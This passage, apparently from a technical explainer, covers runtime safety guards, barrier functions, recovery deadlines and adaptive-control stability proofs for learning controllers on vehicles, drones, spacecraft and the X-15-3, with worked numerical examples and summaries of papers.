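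If we ignore the delay, the delivery vehicle with gap d and speed v has h = d − v²/10. If the vehicle brakes at b metres per second squared, then dh/dt = −v + vb/5. With γ = 1 per second, the inequality becomes b ≥ 5(1 − h/v). At 10 metres per second, the guard requires no braking when the gap is 20 metres, 2.5 metres per second squared at 15 metres, 4 at 12 metres and the full 5 at 10 metres. The braking builds gradually, but it begins earlier than with the plain switch. A real guard would need extra margin for the 0.2-second delay.

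The barrier function h is hard to find. For one vehicle and one obstacle, it follows from the stopping distance, but Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note in *Recoverability, Not Invariance* that constructing a valid barrier function is hard and scales poorly with the number of state variables. An alternative, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, computes the largest possible safe set exactly, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Some barrier functions also learn in operation, and a guard that uses one needs a proof about the learning rule.

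Even a valid certificate takes time to evaluate. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) argues that evaluating barrier functions or reachable sets continuously takes too much computation, so controllers must work from sampled results that go out of date. It proposes calculating in advance how long each result remains valid. The scheduling software then needs no model of the plant to decide when to recompute, although the engineers still need one for the advance calculation.

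A predictive filter removes the need to describe the safe set in advance. Before passing on a command, it simulates the command followed by the backup's manoeuvre, and checks that the predicted path breaks no limit and ends in a state known to be safe. If the delivery vehicle is 14 metres from a lorry and the learner commands it to hold 10 metres per second for another 0.2 seconds, the filter predicts a gap of 12 metres, from which the backup can just stop. It accepts the command, but would reject it if the vehicle were 12 metres away. Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) point out that the backup need never take control, because it mainly serves to show that a safe way out still exists.

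*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) lets the main controller leave the region that the backup can handle if it first gives the guard a sequence of commands that leads back. The guard checks the sequence by simulating it, stores it and applies only the first command, then requires a new sequence at the next step. If the new sequence fails the check, the guard carries out the stored one and then hands control to the backup permanently. A main controller that learns can therefore use manoeuvres that the backup lacks, but only if they work in the guard's simulation.

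Predictive filters handle moving obstacles and changes in the model more easily than a fixed set does, because engineers only have to update the simulation. But the filter has to run that simulation at every step, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise. A simulation that checks the path only at intervals may also miss a brief violation between checks, unless engineers add a margin to cover it.

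### Any learner, but not any plant

The argument for the 12-metre limit depends on almost no facts about the learner, but it does depend on how well the brakes work. If they have weakened unnoticed and the vehicle slows at only 3 metres per second squared, stopping takes 2 metres for the delay and 16.7 for the braking, or 18.7 in all. The guard still acts at 12 metres, which leaves 10 metres for braking after the delay, so the vehicle hits the lorry at √(100 − 2 × 3 × 10) ≈ 6.3 metres per second.

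| Actual deceleration (m/s²) | Gap needed at 10 m/s (m) | Impact speed if the guard acts at 12 m (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.0 | No impact |
| 4 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 18.7 | 6.3 |
| 2.5 | 22.0 | 7.1 |

The guard's software has no fault in this example and has done what the engineers verified. The other designs depend on the brakes in the same way. The barrier function above would start braking at 20 metres, but the vehicle would get only 60% of the commanded braking and would still hit the lorry at about 5 metres per second. A predictive filter would simulate a stop that the vehicle can no longer make.

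A learner that had noticed the fault could brake at 19 metres, and the guard would not prevent it. But the vehicle's safety would then depend on the learner, and nobody has proved anything about the learner.

The engineer can design the guard for the weakest brakes it has to cover. If those brakes give half force, the limit at 10 metres per second is 22 metres, made up of the 20 metres worked out earlier for half force and 2 metres travelled during the delay. The vehicle must then drive more slowly. Where parked lorries leave only 15 metres of clear road, a guard designed for full braking would allow 11.3 metres per second, and one designed for half force would allow 8.2. Re-estimating the brakes during operation would recover some of that speed, but the guard would then depend on an estimate that can be wrong.

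*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extends the architecture to handle physical damage. It adds a monitor that estimates how far the plant's behaviour departs from the model. The guard switches to the backup if this estimate exceeds a threshold, even when the state still looks safe, or if the state is about to leave the safe region. The backup is a robust controller that keeps the damaged plant within a calculable error of an ideal model, and the designers shrink the safe region to allow for that error. One version of the backup is itself an adaptive controller, so its guarantee depends on a proof about how it adapts.

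The example is a cart that balances a pole, with damaged wheels that increase friction. The proof requires known limits on how much each failure changes the plant's behaviour and a minimum time between failures. It also assumes that no sensor or actuator fails. Taken literally, this assumption excludes the delivery vehicle's weak brakes, since a brake is an actuator. An engineer might be able to treat the lost braking force as a disturbance of limited size, but would have to show that it fits the equations.

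Limits of this kind are harder to set for an aircraft. Rushby considers certification within stated damage assumptions a fairly standard problem, but he thinks useful assumptions are almost impossible to state. For instance, assuming that the aircraft may lose any part of one flight surface doesn't specify whether the part came off cleanly or is still flapping. Outside the assumptions, he expects only weak assurance, based on simulations.

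### When the guard stops a recovery

A guard can also prevent the learner from dealing with a fault it could have handled. Suppose a spacecraft must not spin faster than 1 degree per second, and it is spinning at 0.9 when a fault reverses one of its actuators. The controller commands it to slow down, but its spin increases by 0.1 degrees per second every second. After two seconds the spin has reached 1.1, and the controller has enough data to work out that the actuator is reversed. It then reverses its command, and a second later the spin is back at the limit and falling.

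The spacecraft was over the limit for two seconds, and the data from those seconds helped the controller identify the fault. A latched guard would have switched to its backup at the first breach. If that backup had been designed for actuators that worked normally, it would have kept spinning the spacecraft up.

A system still cannot safely leave its true safe set. The learner has left only the region that the guard treats as safe, which engineers often make smaller than the true set because exact sets are too hard to compute. Whether an excursion is acceptable depends on how much room lies between the guard's limit and actual harm. A spacecraft with a limit of 1 degree per second has plenty of room if it can tolerate 3. The delivery vehicle has no room beyond its 12-metre limit, because after that even sound brakes cannot prevent a collision.

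An unlatched guard does not solve the problem either, since coming back inside a limit does not prove that the controller has recovered. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) simulates two controllers designed with imperfect knowledge of the plant, both starting outside the safe set. One adapts and adds a margin for its remaining error. It enters the set after 0.53 seconds and stays there. The other has no such margin. It enters after 0.71 seconds but soon leaves, and is far outside when the simulation ends at 5 seconds. A guard that returned control as soon as the system entered the safe set would have returned it to both controllers.

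The paper also uses the plant's equations to derive an upper bound of 2.32 seconds on the adaptive controller's recovery time, more than four times as long as the recovery actually took. A guard could wait that long before treating the controller as failed, provided that the real plant behaves as the equations predict.

### Setting a deadline from recorded recoveries

When no such bound is available, engineers can set a deadline from data. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, does this for a simulated spacecraft whose controller infers actuator faults during flight and compensates for them. A latched guard that puts the spacecraft into a safe hold suppressed even a capable controller, so Shojaei gave the guard a recovery deadline to allow for the possibility that the controller may still be adapting.

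The deadline comes from a statistical method called split conformal prediction. Suppose engineers simulate 99 faults not used to train the controller, record how long the controller takes to recover from each, and sort the times. If a new fault comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its recovery time is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In the first 95 places, it is at or below the 95th smallest recorded time, so that time is the 95% deadline. In general, with n recorded times and an accepted miss rate α, the deadline is the kth smallest time, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

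The method needs no model of the controller and no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But if the controller never recovers from some faults, engineers must count those recovery times as infinite. If five or more of the 99 times are infinite, so is the 95th smallest, and there is no 95% deadline. The engineers can then accept a lower percentage or use only the successful recoveries, but with the second option the 95% applies only to faults the controller can handle.

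In Shojaei's simulations, the learned controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator and 94.4% of faults that changed an actuator's strength, provided the faults were within the range used in training. A conventional controller that ignored faults recovered from none, so switching to a backup of that type would not have helped. The best conventional adaptive controller recovered from 55% of the changes in strength. With the recovery deadline in place, the learned controller remained 94.5% autonomous, and the guard still caught the cases in which the controller failed to recover.

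These results depend on which faults occur. A retrained controller recovered from only 57 to 67% of faults outside its training range. Training it on four times as much data from inside that range made it perform worse, while training it on a wider range of faults helped. The deadline has the same weakness, because 99 recorded recoveries from moderate faults are weak evidence about recovery from a severe one. Engineers cannot choose to simulate a fault they have not foreseen, although it may resemble some that they did simulate.

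The 95% is also an average over all the faults. If nine faults in ten are mild and the controller always recovers from them in time, it could miss the deadline for half of the severe ones and still achieve 95%. The method also needs a great many records to support a very strong claim. For a miss rate of one in a million, engineers would need at least 999,999 recovery times. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) applies a form of conformal prediction that adapts to changing conditions and considers how serious errors are, but adjusting after an error is too late if the error was a crash.

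The plant may come to harm before the deadline passes, so the guard needs two limits. Crossing the inner limit starts the deadline clock, and crossing the outer one brings in the backup at once. For the spacecraft, these might be 1 and 2 degrees per second, if engineers can show that the backup still works at 2 with the faults in question. The deadline makes the guard less likely to interrupt a good recovery, while the safety guarantee comes from the outer limit and the backup.

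### Certifying the way back

In November 2026, Berrueta and colleagues proposed certifying recoverability, which means that a trusted recovery mode can still take over and bring the plant back. They prove nothing about the behaviour of the controller in normal use, so it can be learned or experimental. Many safety proofs instead show that a controller keeps the plant inside a fixed set for ever, a property that engineers call forward invariance. Proving this for the normal controller requires a model that is accurate wherever that controller goes, including the extreme conditions in which models are worst.

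The design begins with a reference path for the recovery mode to follow and a tube calculated around that path. Within the tube, the recovery mode shrinks the distance to the path at a known rate γ, so a distance of L₀ at the switch is at most L₀e^(−γt) after t seconds. The tube must lie inside the safety limits, and the recovery mode must never need more force than the actuators can supply. The monitor repeatedly checks that the plant is still in the tube and will remain there until the next check. If not, it switches to the recovery mode.

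The proof allows for some error in the model. If disturbances push the plant away from the path at a speed of at most D, the plant stays in a tube of radius r as long as D ≤ γr. For example, if r is 1 metre and γ is 0.5 per second, the recovery mode can withstand a push of up to 0.5 metres per second. Under a steady push of 0.2 metres per second, the plant would eventually stay within 0.4 metres of the path.

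Berrueta and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, that had to fly past an obstacle of uncertain size. The normal controller assumed too small a radius, 0.3 metres, while the recovery mode allowed for the largest possible radius, 0.8 metres. The quadrotor reached its goal safely in all 20 trials and took 5.2 seconds on average. A barrier function combined with the same recovery mode was also safe in every trial but took 6.7 seconds, because it kept modifying the commands near its limit. The faster flights passed closer to the obstacle, with a minimum clearance of 15 centimetres rather than 23.

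A standard barrier function crashed in all 20 trials, but it had the wrong obstacle size and no recovery mode. The crashes show what can happen when a guard has a wrong model, not that barrier functions are worse in general. The researchers also ran their method on a full-size racing car in the rain, where it repeatedly brought the car back from an aggressive line to a cautious one. The car's computer approximated some of the exact calculations, so these runs support the method experimentally, but the proof does not directly cover them.

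Recoverability is close to the original Simplex idea, as Berrueta and colleagues acknowledge. Their method adds a rate of return and a quick test of whether the plant is still in the tube, and it does not change the learner's commands before the switch. It gives a learner no time to identify a fault once the plant is outside the tube. The basic form also switches only once, and handing control back would require a further condition. An engineer could combine the method with Shojaei's deadline by starting the clock when the plant reaches a limit well inside the tube, and switching at once if the plant is about to leave the tube.

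The recovery mode also has to still work after the event. On the delivery vehicle, the recovery mode is braking, so weak brakes impair it too, and the certificate holds only if the lost braking force is within the margin for disturbances. A separate brake on the motor would let the guard stop the vehicle without the damaged brakes, but the engineer would have to recalculate the stopping distance for that brake alone.

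## Bounding the learning rule itself

On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3, a NASA rocket plane with an adaptive flight controller, broke up while descending from 266,000 feet (81 kilometres), killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. If no backup controller would still work after a fault, the safety claim has to be about the learning rule, and engineers have to work out beforehand how far the aircraft can stray while the controller adjusts.

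### How the X-15's controller adapted

NASA flew three X-15s, and only the third had the adaptive controller, the MH-96. The other two used a fixed gain. The gain is how many degrees the controller moves a tail surface for each degree per second of error in the aircraft's rotation rate. Tail surfaces have little effect in thin air, so the gain needs to be high there. With the same gain in dense air, the controller would overcorrect and make the aircraft oscillate.

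The MH-96 set its gain without measuring the air. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), a filter picked out the part of the signal near the frequency at which the control loop would start to oscillate, and a circuit compared the size of that oscillation with a preset threshold. The gain rose when the oscillation was below the threshold and fell when it was above. In theory, this kept the gain close to its critical value, beyond which the loop is unstable.

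The controller flew 65 times. Pilots generally rated it as highly as the fixed-gain system, and preferred it for flights out of the atmosphere. But the rule relied on a single signal, and *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (Thompson and Welsh, 1970) describes two ways that signal could lead to the wrong gain. Turbulence, electrical noise or the pilot's own movements could resemble an oscillation, and the gain would fall too low. A large, slow command could saturate the electronics and hide a real oscillation, and the gain would rise too high. NASA reports two flights on which saturation briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll.

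Both errors occurred on the last flight. About a minute after launch, electrical noise, probably from an experiment in a wing pod, began to push the gain down. This would have mattered little in the atmosphere, where the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the small rockets that steered it in near-vacuum switched on automatically when the average gain reached 90% and off when it fell to 60%, so they were off for most of the time Adams needed them. Nothing in the cockpit showed him this.

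The pilot apparently misread a display and turned the aircraft until it was flying sideways. At about 240,000 feet it went into a spin. A circuit designed to detect a broken gyroscope then switched off the yaw damping, because the aircraft was turning faster than 20 degrees per second. The large commands and rotation rates also hid the oscillation that would normally have lowered the gain, so the gain rose to its maximum.

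The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and fell into thicker air with the gain still too high. Its tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees as fast as their actuators could move them. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, Adams lost control of both, and the aircraft broke up at about 60,000 feet.

### Would a stability proof have saved the aircraft?

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008) simulated the aircraft and the MH-96 in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand surface that controlled pitch and roll, starting 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and spun, and its gain oscillated as in the accident. Unlike in the accident, the wing-rocking manoeuvre before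 the peak was not excessive, and the simulated aircraft never came out of its spin.

Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a controller that had a stability proof. It combined a fixed controller, designed at 10 points along the planned flight, with an adaptive part meant to keep the aircraft's response close to that of a reference model, a simulated aircraft that responds as the designers want. With the same fault, the aircraft under the new controller completed the manoeuvre almost as well as an undamaged one would have, although the weakened surface was only as effective as one that could move 6 degrees instead of 30. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

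The simulation does not support such a broad conclusion. The new controller's equations assume that a fault multiplies the effectiveness of each control surface by an unknown constant, and the simulated fault multiplies the effectiveness of one surface by 0.2. The experiment therefore tests the controller on the kind of fault it was designed to handle. Thompson and Welsh, who had recorded data from the flight, describe noise that disturbed the gain and the steering rockets, not a weakened tail surface. The stability analysis also applies only to flight near the planned path, not to an aircraft flying sideways.

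The comparison also changes more than the learning rule. The new controller measured more quantities than the MH-96, and its fixed part was better, so either difference could account for some of the recovery. A simple automatic controller, which could not misread a display, replaced the pilot.

Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, analysed the accident as a failure of the whole system. They pointed to oversights in cockpit design and to failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments, which affected both the pilot's decisions and the aircraft's motion. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, were more cautious than before and examined how the interaction between controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash. A better learning rule might have prevented the final oscillation, but it would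 not have corrected the display that Adams misread.

### A stability proof in the simplest case

The usual way to prove that an adaptive controller is stable is to find a quantity, rather like energy, that combines the plant's error with the learner's error and never rises. Suppose a tall load has shifted on the delivery vehicle and is leaning by x degrees. In a much simplified model,

dx/dt = θx + u,

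where u is a correction from the suspension and θ is a constant that describes how quickly the lean grows by itself. Nobody knows θ, so the controller keeps an estimate of it, θ̂, and applies

u = −kx − θ̂x.

The term −θ̂x is meant to cancel the growth, and −kx, with k positive, brings the load upright. The learning rule is

dθ̂/dt = γx²,

so the estimate rises for as long as the load leans, and γ sets how fast.

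Let e = θ̂ − θ be the error in the estimate. Putting u into the first equation gives dx/dt = −kx − ex. Now define

V = x²/2 + e²/(2γ).

Since θ is constant, e changes at the same rate as θ̂, and

dV/dt = x(−kx − ex) + (e/γ)(γx²) = −kx².

The two terms containing e cancel whatever its value, which is why the designers chose γx² as the learning rule. The result is never positive, so V never rises above its starting value. As neither part of V can be negative, x²/2 can never exceed that value either, and

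|x| ≤ √(x₀² + e₀²/γ),

where x₀ and e₀ are the lean and the error at the start. A further step in the proof shows that x tends to zero. This is a theorem, and engineers can use it without knowing θ, provided they can limit the initial error.

With an initial lean of 1 degree and an initial error of 3, the bound on the lean is √10, or about 3.2 degrees, for γ = 1, and √2, or about 1.4 degrees, for γ = 9. If the load topples at 2 degrees, the proof rules out an accident only with the faster learning, γ = 9. With γ = 1, the load can topple even though the controller is stable. If k = 1 and the estimate starts 3 too low, the exact solution of the equations peaks at 2.24 degrees and stays above 2 from 0.43 to 0.86 seconds.

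The controller can also recover without the estimate becoming correct. In the same example, θ̂ finishes about 1.2 too high with γ = 1 and about 2.6 too high with γ = 9, because learning stops once the load is upright. Engineers therefore cannot rely on the estimate to diagnose the fault.

A fixed controller may be enough without learning. If engineers know the error is at most 3, they can set k = 4 and keep θ̂ fixed. Then dx/dt is −x even in the worst case, so the lean shrinks from the start. Thompson and Welsh made a similar point about the X-15, which handled satisfactorily with fixed gains beyond Mach 6. They wanted designers to show that an adaptive system had distinct advantages before choosing one. Learning is worth considering when no single gain suits the whole range of possible faults.

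The proof also assumes that the suspension can supply a correction of any size instantly. Suppose θ is 3, the estimate starts at zero, and the correction is limited to 5. Beyond a lean of 5/3 (1.67) degrees, even the full correction cannot stop the load from falling. With γ = 1 and k = 1, the lean passes that point after 0.29 seconds, when the controller is using only half of the available correction. Dydek and colleagues dealt with such limits by calculating how much of the error came from saturated actuators and having the controller learn only from the rest.

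Both proofs assume that engineers know which way the actuator pushes. If a fault reversed the direction of the suspension's push, each correction would increase the lean, and the learning rule would respond with larger corrections.

### Why faster learning can destabilise the plant

Increasing γ lowers the bound, and with γ = 900 the lean could never exceed 1.005 degrees if the equation described everything in the plant. But the equation leaves out the time actuators take to respond, the flexing of the structure and the delays in filters, which engineers call unmodelled dynamics. In 1985 Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that standard adaptive controllers, all with stability proofs, could become unstable when the plant had fast dynamics that the proofs left out. Even a small persistent disturbance could make the gain drift upwards until it excited those fast dynamics.

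The leaning load shows how this can happen. Suppose the suspension responds through two successive lags of 0.05 seconds each, and θ is 3. A standard stability calculation then shows that the total gain, k + θ̂, has to stay below about 29. The learning rule can only raise θ̂, because x² is never negative. If sensor noise keeps the measured lean at around 0.1 degrees, θ̂ rises by 0.01γ every second. The total gain then takes 37 minutes to rise from 7 to 29 with γ = 1, but only 4 minutes with γ = 9. During that time the load stands almost upright and the controller seems to be working well.

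The MH-96's developers encountered several such effects before the first flight. According to NASA, play in the X-15's control linkages kept the tail surfaces from responding to small movements. The gain could meanwhile drift past its critical value, and the controls then shook in the pilot's hands. Earlier tests on an F-101 had not revealed this problem because that aircraft had less play. The horizontal tail could also resonate, so the developers added a filter to block its resonant frequency. The filter's delay caused other oscillations, and they had to lower both the maximum and minimum gain to reach an acceptable compromise.

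Engineers allow for effects like these in a fixed controller with a gain margin, which is how much the gain could rise before the loop becomes unstable, and a phase margin, which is how much extra lag the loop could tolerate. Dydek (2007), in *Robustness Margins and High Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, notes that these tools do not apply to adaptive controllers. A margin calculated for the current gain can disappear as the controller learns.

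### Projection, dead zones and limited authority

Projection keeps the learned parameters inside a range that engineers set in advance. If they know that θ lies between 0 and 5, they can stop θ̂ from rising above 5. With k = 1, the total gain then cannot exceed 6, far below 29, however long the noise lasts.

The stability proof still holds under projection as long as the true θ is in the range. When projection holds θ̂ at 5, e cannot be negative, and dV/dt becomes −kx² − ex², which is no higher than before. But if the true θ is 8, a total gain of 6 leaves dx/dt = 2x, and the load falls. Engineers must therefore choose a range wide enough for the faults they want to cover and narrow enough for the unmodelled dynamics, and such a range may not exist. Dydek and colleagues used a softer projection that pulls the parameters back once their overall size passes a known limit.

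A dead zone stops the learning while the error is small. If noise never moves the measurement by more than 0.2 degrees, the controller can ignore any measured lean below 0.2 degrees. Noise alone then cannot make the estimate drift. However, the proof no longer shows that the lean goes to zero, only that it falls to somewhere near the edge of the dead zone. The dead zone also delays learning about a fault whose effect starts small.

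Limited authority caps the command the learner can add, as a limiter did on NASA's NF-15B research aircraft. A bad correction then acts on the fixed controller as a disturbance of known maximum size. Suppose θ = 0 for a normal load and k = 1. If the learned command cannot exceed 1, a completely wrong learner can hold the load at a lean of at most 1 degree.

A cap that is safe for the normal load may be too small for the fault. If θ rises to 3, a learner with a cap of 1 cannot recover the load from a lean of more than 0.5 degrees. With a cap of 4, it could recover the load from any lean below 2 degrees, but a wrong learner could then push a normal load to 4 degrees, past the 2 degrees at which it topples. A stronger fixed controller reduces this conflict. With k = 3 and a cap of 4, a wrong learner could push the normal load to at most 1.3 degrees, and a correct one could recover the shifted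 load from any lean at which the suspension still had enough force.

### Barrier functions that learn in flight

A stability proof gives a bound that engineers must then compare with the safety limit. A control barrier function starts from that limit, but it needs an accurate model of the plant. Researchers have tried to combine the two by training a neural network in flight to predict what the model leaves out.

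In *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2025) tested this on a 38-gram drone. The controller used the barrier function to correct commands 100 times a second, while a separate program trained the network on the last 10 seconds of data. Each round of training took about 0.5 to 1.3 seconds, depending on the network's size, and the controller used the previous version until the new one was ready. The result was a slow and noisy start, which Pan and colleagues call a learning delay.

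In every test, the drone's reference path lay inside a forbidden zone, so the barrier function had to keep pushing the drone out. In simulation, the drone that learned online spent between 38% and 52% of the time inside the zone, depending on the disturbance. In a real wind of 18 kilometres an hour, it spent 35% of the time there, compared with 31% for a barrier function that did not learn. A network trained beforehand on 350 seconds of flight reduced this to 16%.

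The on-line learner did improve, and after the first minute it stayed closer to the edge of the zone, on average, than the barrier function without learning. But if the edge had been a wall, the drone would have hit it before it had learned enough. These results are experimental, and the paper has no theorem that bounds the violations during the learning delay.

### Adding a margin for what the network has not learned

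In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) added a safety margin that depends on how accurate the network's recent predictions are. Ten times a second, a program compares those predictions with what the drone did and sets the margin using a form of conformal prediction that gives the newest errors the most weight. The barrier function must then hold for the worst model error within that margin. The drone therefore keeps further away when the network predicts badly and can come closer as the predictions improve.

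They proved a theorem about the size of this margin. If the network's prediction of the drone's state is within q of the truth with a stated probability, then the error in the learned model is, with a somewhat lower probability, at most

(L_t l_t + L_h l_h)/2 + (L_h + 2)q.

L_t limits how sharply the true disturbance changes from one state to another, and L_h does the same for the learned disturbance. The constants l_t and l_h limit how fast the true and predicted states change. Engineers can build L_h into the network, but they have to assume a value for L_t because it describes the unforeseen disturbance. That assumption might fail at the edge of a strong jet of air, where the wind changes a lot over a few centimetres.

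The term that does not contain q also sets a minimum margin. If L_t l_t and L_h l_h are both 1, the margin is at least 1 even when the network predicts the drone's state perfectly. In simulations with a disturbance that changed over time, the theorem's margin kept the drone with the on-line learner 2.6 metres from the obstacle's surface on average. With a robust barrier function that did not learn a model, the drone stayed only 1.6 metres away, so the theorem's margin removed the benefit of learning in this case.

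Pan and colleagues also tried an approximate margin, calculated by estimating the disturbance from successive measurements. With this margin, the learner stayed an average of 0.36 metres from the obstacle and never touched it in 10 trials. The theorem does not cover the approximate margin, because the margin's accuracy depends on how good those estimates are.

The probability in the theorem applies to each moment separately, not to a whole flight. The simulations used a probability of 60%, so the margin could be too small 40% of the time. No collisions occurred, probably because a model error does harm only when it pushes the drone towards an obstacle. Coverage took about 10 seconds of data to reach the intended level, so the margin was least reliable at the start, when the network was also at its worst.

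They then flew the real drone around two obstacles in a 27 km/h wind. They used the approximate margin, set to 90%, so the results are again experimental. The table gives averages over five trials.

| Controller | Time past the limit | Average distance from the limit (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust barrier function, no learned model | 0.06% | 0.27 |
| On-line learning after about 4 seconds of data | 1.43% | 0.18 |
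| On-line learning after 20 seconds of data | 0.38% | 0.16 |
| Network trained on one earlier flight | 0.41% | 0.14 |
| Network trained on two earlier flights | 1.38% | 0.12 |
| Older adaptive barrier functions | 53% | 0.06 |

Learning allowed the drone to fly closer to the obstacles, but it crossed the limit more often than with the robust barrier function. 0.38% of a 150-second flight is a little over half a second. An engineer could move the limit outwards to allow for these crossings. The drone that began learning after 4 seconds went about 12 centimetres past the limit at its worst point, on average. Adding 12 centimetres to its usual distance would put it 30 centimetres away, which is further than the robust barrier function kept it without learning.

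The drone that waited for 20 seconds of data exceeded the limit by less than a centimetre on average, so a small extra margin would preserve most of its advantage. This suggests keeping the robust margin until the learner has enough data, although five trials are too few to choose the margin for a safety claim.

### Corrections with a fixed cap

*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) combines projection, a dead zone and limited authority for robots controlled by a neural network. The network stays frozen, and a small second controller adds a correction to each of its commands. This residual controller learns from the difference between the joints' current motion and their motion in a fault-free recording.

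The residual controller has fixed limits on its gain, its learned weights and the processed sensor signals that it multiplies by those weights. Its correction can never exceed the product of the three limits, so limits of 0.5, 2 and 1 would allow a correction of at most 1. This simple theorem holds for every fault and every history of learning. The gain also decays towards zero while the robot performs normally, which returns control to the frozen network.

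A bounded correction does not guarantee bounded motion, since a small push at the wrong moment can make a walking robot fall. Jayasinghe and colleagues say they provide no formal stability guarantee. To provide one, engineers would have to prove that the frozen network keeps the robot safe under any disturbance up to the cap, and such proofs are rare for neural networks that control walking.

The evidence for recovery comes from simulation. With weakened actuators, a two-legged running robot's average score rose from 3,612 to 7,239, and a humanoid's rose from 8,168 to 13,981. The scores measure task performance, so they do not show how often the robots came close to harm. They also varied widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of 5,624 for the humanoid. On the running robot, a controller trained with faults scored slightly higher, at 7,548, and varied far less. However, engineers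 can train a controller this way only for faults they can think of in advance.

Another safeguard could prevent recovery from some faults. The residual controller suppresses any correction that opposes the frozen network's command overall, on the assumption that the network is roughly right. If a fault reverses an actuator, the right correction has to oppose the network, and this safeguard would block it. Jayasinghe and colleagues tested weakened and biased actuators, heavier bodies, stiffer joints and changes in friction, but not reversed actuators.

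## Detecting an unforeseen event and revising the safety limits

A guard or a stability proof protects a machine only while the machine behaves roughly as its model predicts. If an event makes the model inaccurate, the software has to detect this from its own measurements and then change its safety limits. It should shrink the safe set immediately and gather data before widening the set again, and only as far as the data justify.

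Suppose the delivery vehicle keeps the 22-metre gap that allows for losing half its braking force, and it detects that its brakes are weak but not how weak. If it assumes a deceleration of only 1 metre per second squared until it knows more, it must drive no faster than 6.4 metres per second. If gentle test stops then show that it can still decelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the limit rises to 9.0 metres per second. Shrinking the set needlessly means a few minutes of slow driving, but widening it too early could cause a collision.

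In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) apply this order to models of a car's brake system. Their models predict a set of possible behaviours just large enough to contain the measured ones. When a component changes, they first enlarge the set by a cautious amount and then recalibrate it from new measurements. Until they have enough new measurements, the enlarged set is based on engineering judgement and has no statistical guarantee.

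They wrote the procedure for design changes, such as a part from a new supplier, but a fault on the road leaves much less time to follow it. Split conformal prediction, the method behind Shojaei's recovery deadline, needs at least 19 comparable stops after the fault to set a 95% limit on stopping distance, and at least 99 to set a 99% limit.

### Comparing predictions with measurements

The simplest detector tracks the residual, the difference between what the model predicted and what the sensors measured. Suppose a vehicle's brakes have lost 40% of their force, and random noise in the measured deceleration has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared. In an emergency stop, the software commands a deceleration of 5 and gets 3, so the residual is 2, four times the noise, and one reading is enough to reveal the fault. In a gentle stop, it commands 1 and gets 0.6, and the residual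 of 0.4 is smaller than the noise. Averaging 25 independent readings reduces the noise to 0.1, so at ten readings a second the detector can reveal the fault after about 2.5 seconds of gentle braking. If the vehicle has not braked since the fault, there is no residual to detect.

A sensitive detector also raises false alarms. If the alarm sounds whenever a single reading falls short by three standard deviations, noise alone will trigger it about once every 74 seconds of braking. Duracz, Chandy and colleagues (2020) warn in *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* that false alarms can cause needless corrections, or even make a stable system unstable. Their monitor therefore has three possible outputs: continue, change course, or get more data. On a drone that must avoid no-fly zones, getting more data might mean switching on satellite navigation, which uses power. On the delivery vehicle, it could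 mean a short test stop on a clear stretch of road.

The residual should come from a model that does not learn. If the learner also updates the model, the model will soon predict the weak braking correctly, and the residual will return to zero while the brakes are still weak.

### Recognising unfamiliar data

A novelty score measures how much new data differ from the data used in training. One version gives the share of stored normal examples that are at least as unusual as the new one. If 3 of 1,000 are, the score is 0.003. An alarm that sounds when the score is 0.01 or lower will sound on about 1% of normal data, provided new normal data come from the same source as the stored examples.

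This calibration controls false alarms but not missed faults, because engineers set the threshold using only normal data. Zhou and colleagues make this point about a similarly calibrated detector of robot failures. They also warn that raising an alarm threshold merely to reduce interruptions can hide a decline in safety.

Unfamiliar data may be harmless, so the response can be gradual. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) describes an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe using sonar images. When the images begin to differ from the training data, the vehicle slows to its minimum forward speed. If they differ further, it stops using them to estimate the pipe's position. It returns to full speed when the images resemble the training data again.

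### Identifying a fault and checking the answer

A fault classifier is meant to identify what has gone wrong, so that the controller can compensate. In their main experiment, Stojcsics and colleagues paired such a classifier with a second component that determines whether the classifier's output should be trusted. The simulated vehicle had six thrusters, four for horizontal motion and two for vertical. The classifier was a neural network whose inputs were the six thruster commands, the six measured rotation speeds and the commanded change of heading. It assigned these inputs to one of 22 classes, which covered normal operation, a fault in a vertical thruster, and five levels of damage for each horizontal thruster.

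If a horizontal thruster had lost less than half its strength, the controller weakened its partner to match, so that the vehicle would not turn. If the thruster had lost more than half, the controller switched off both.

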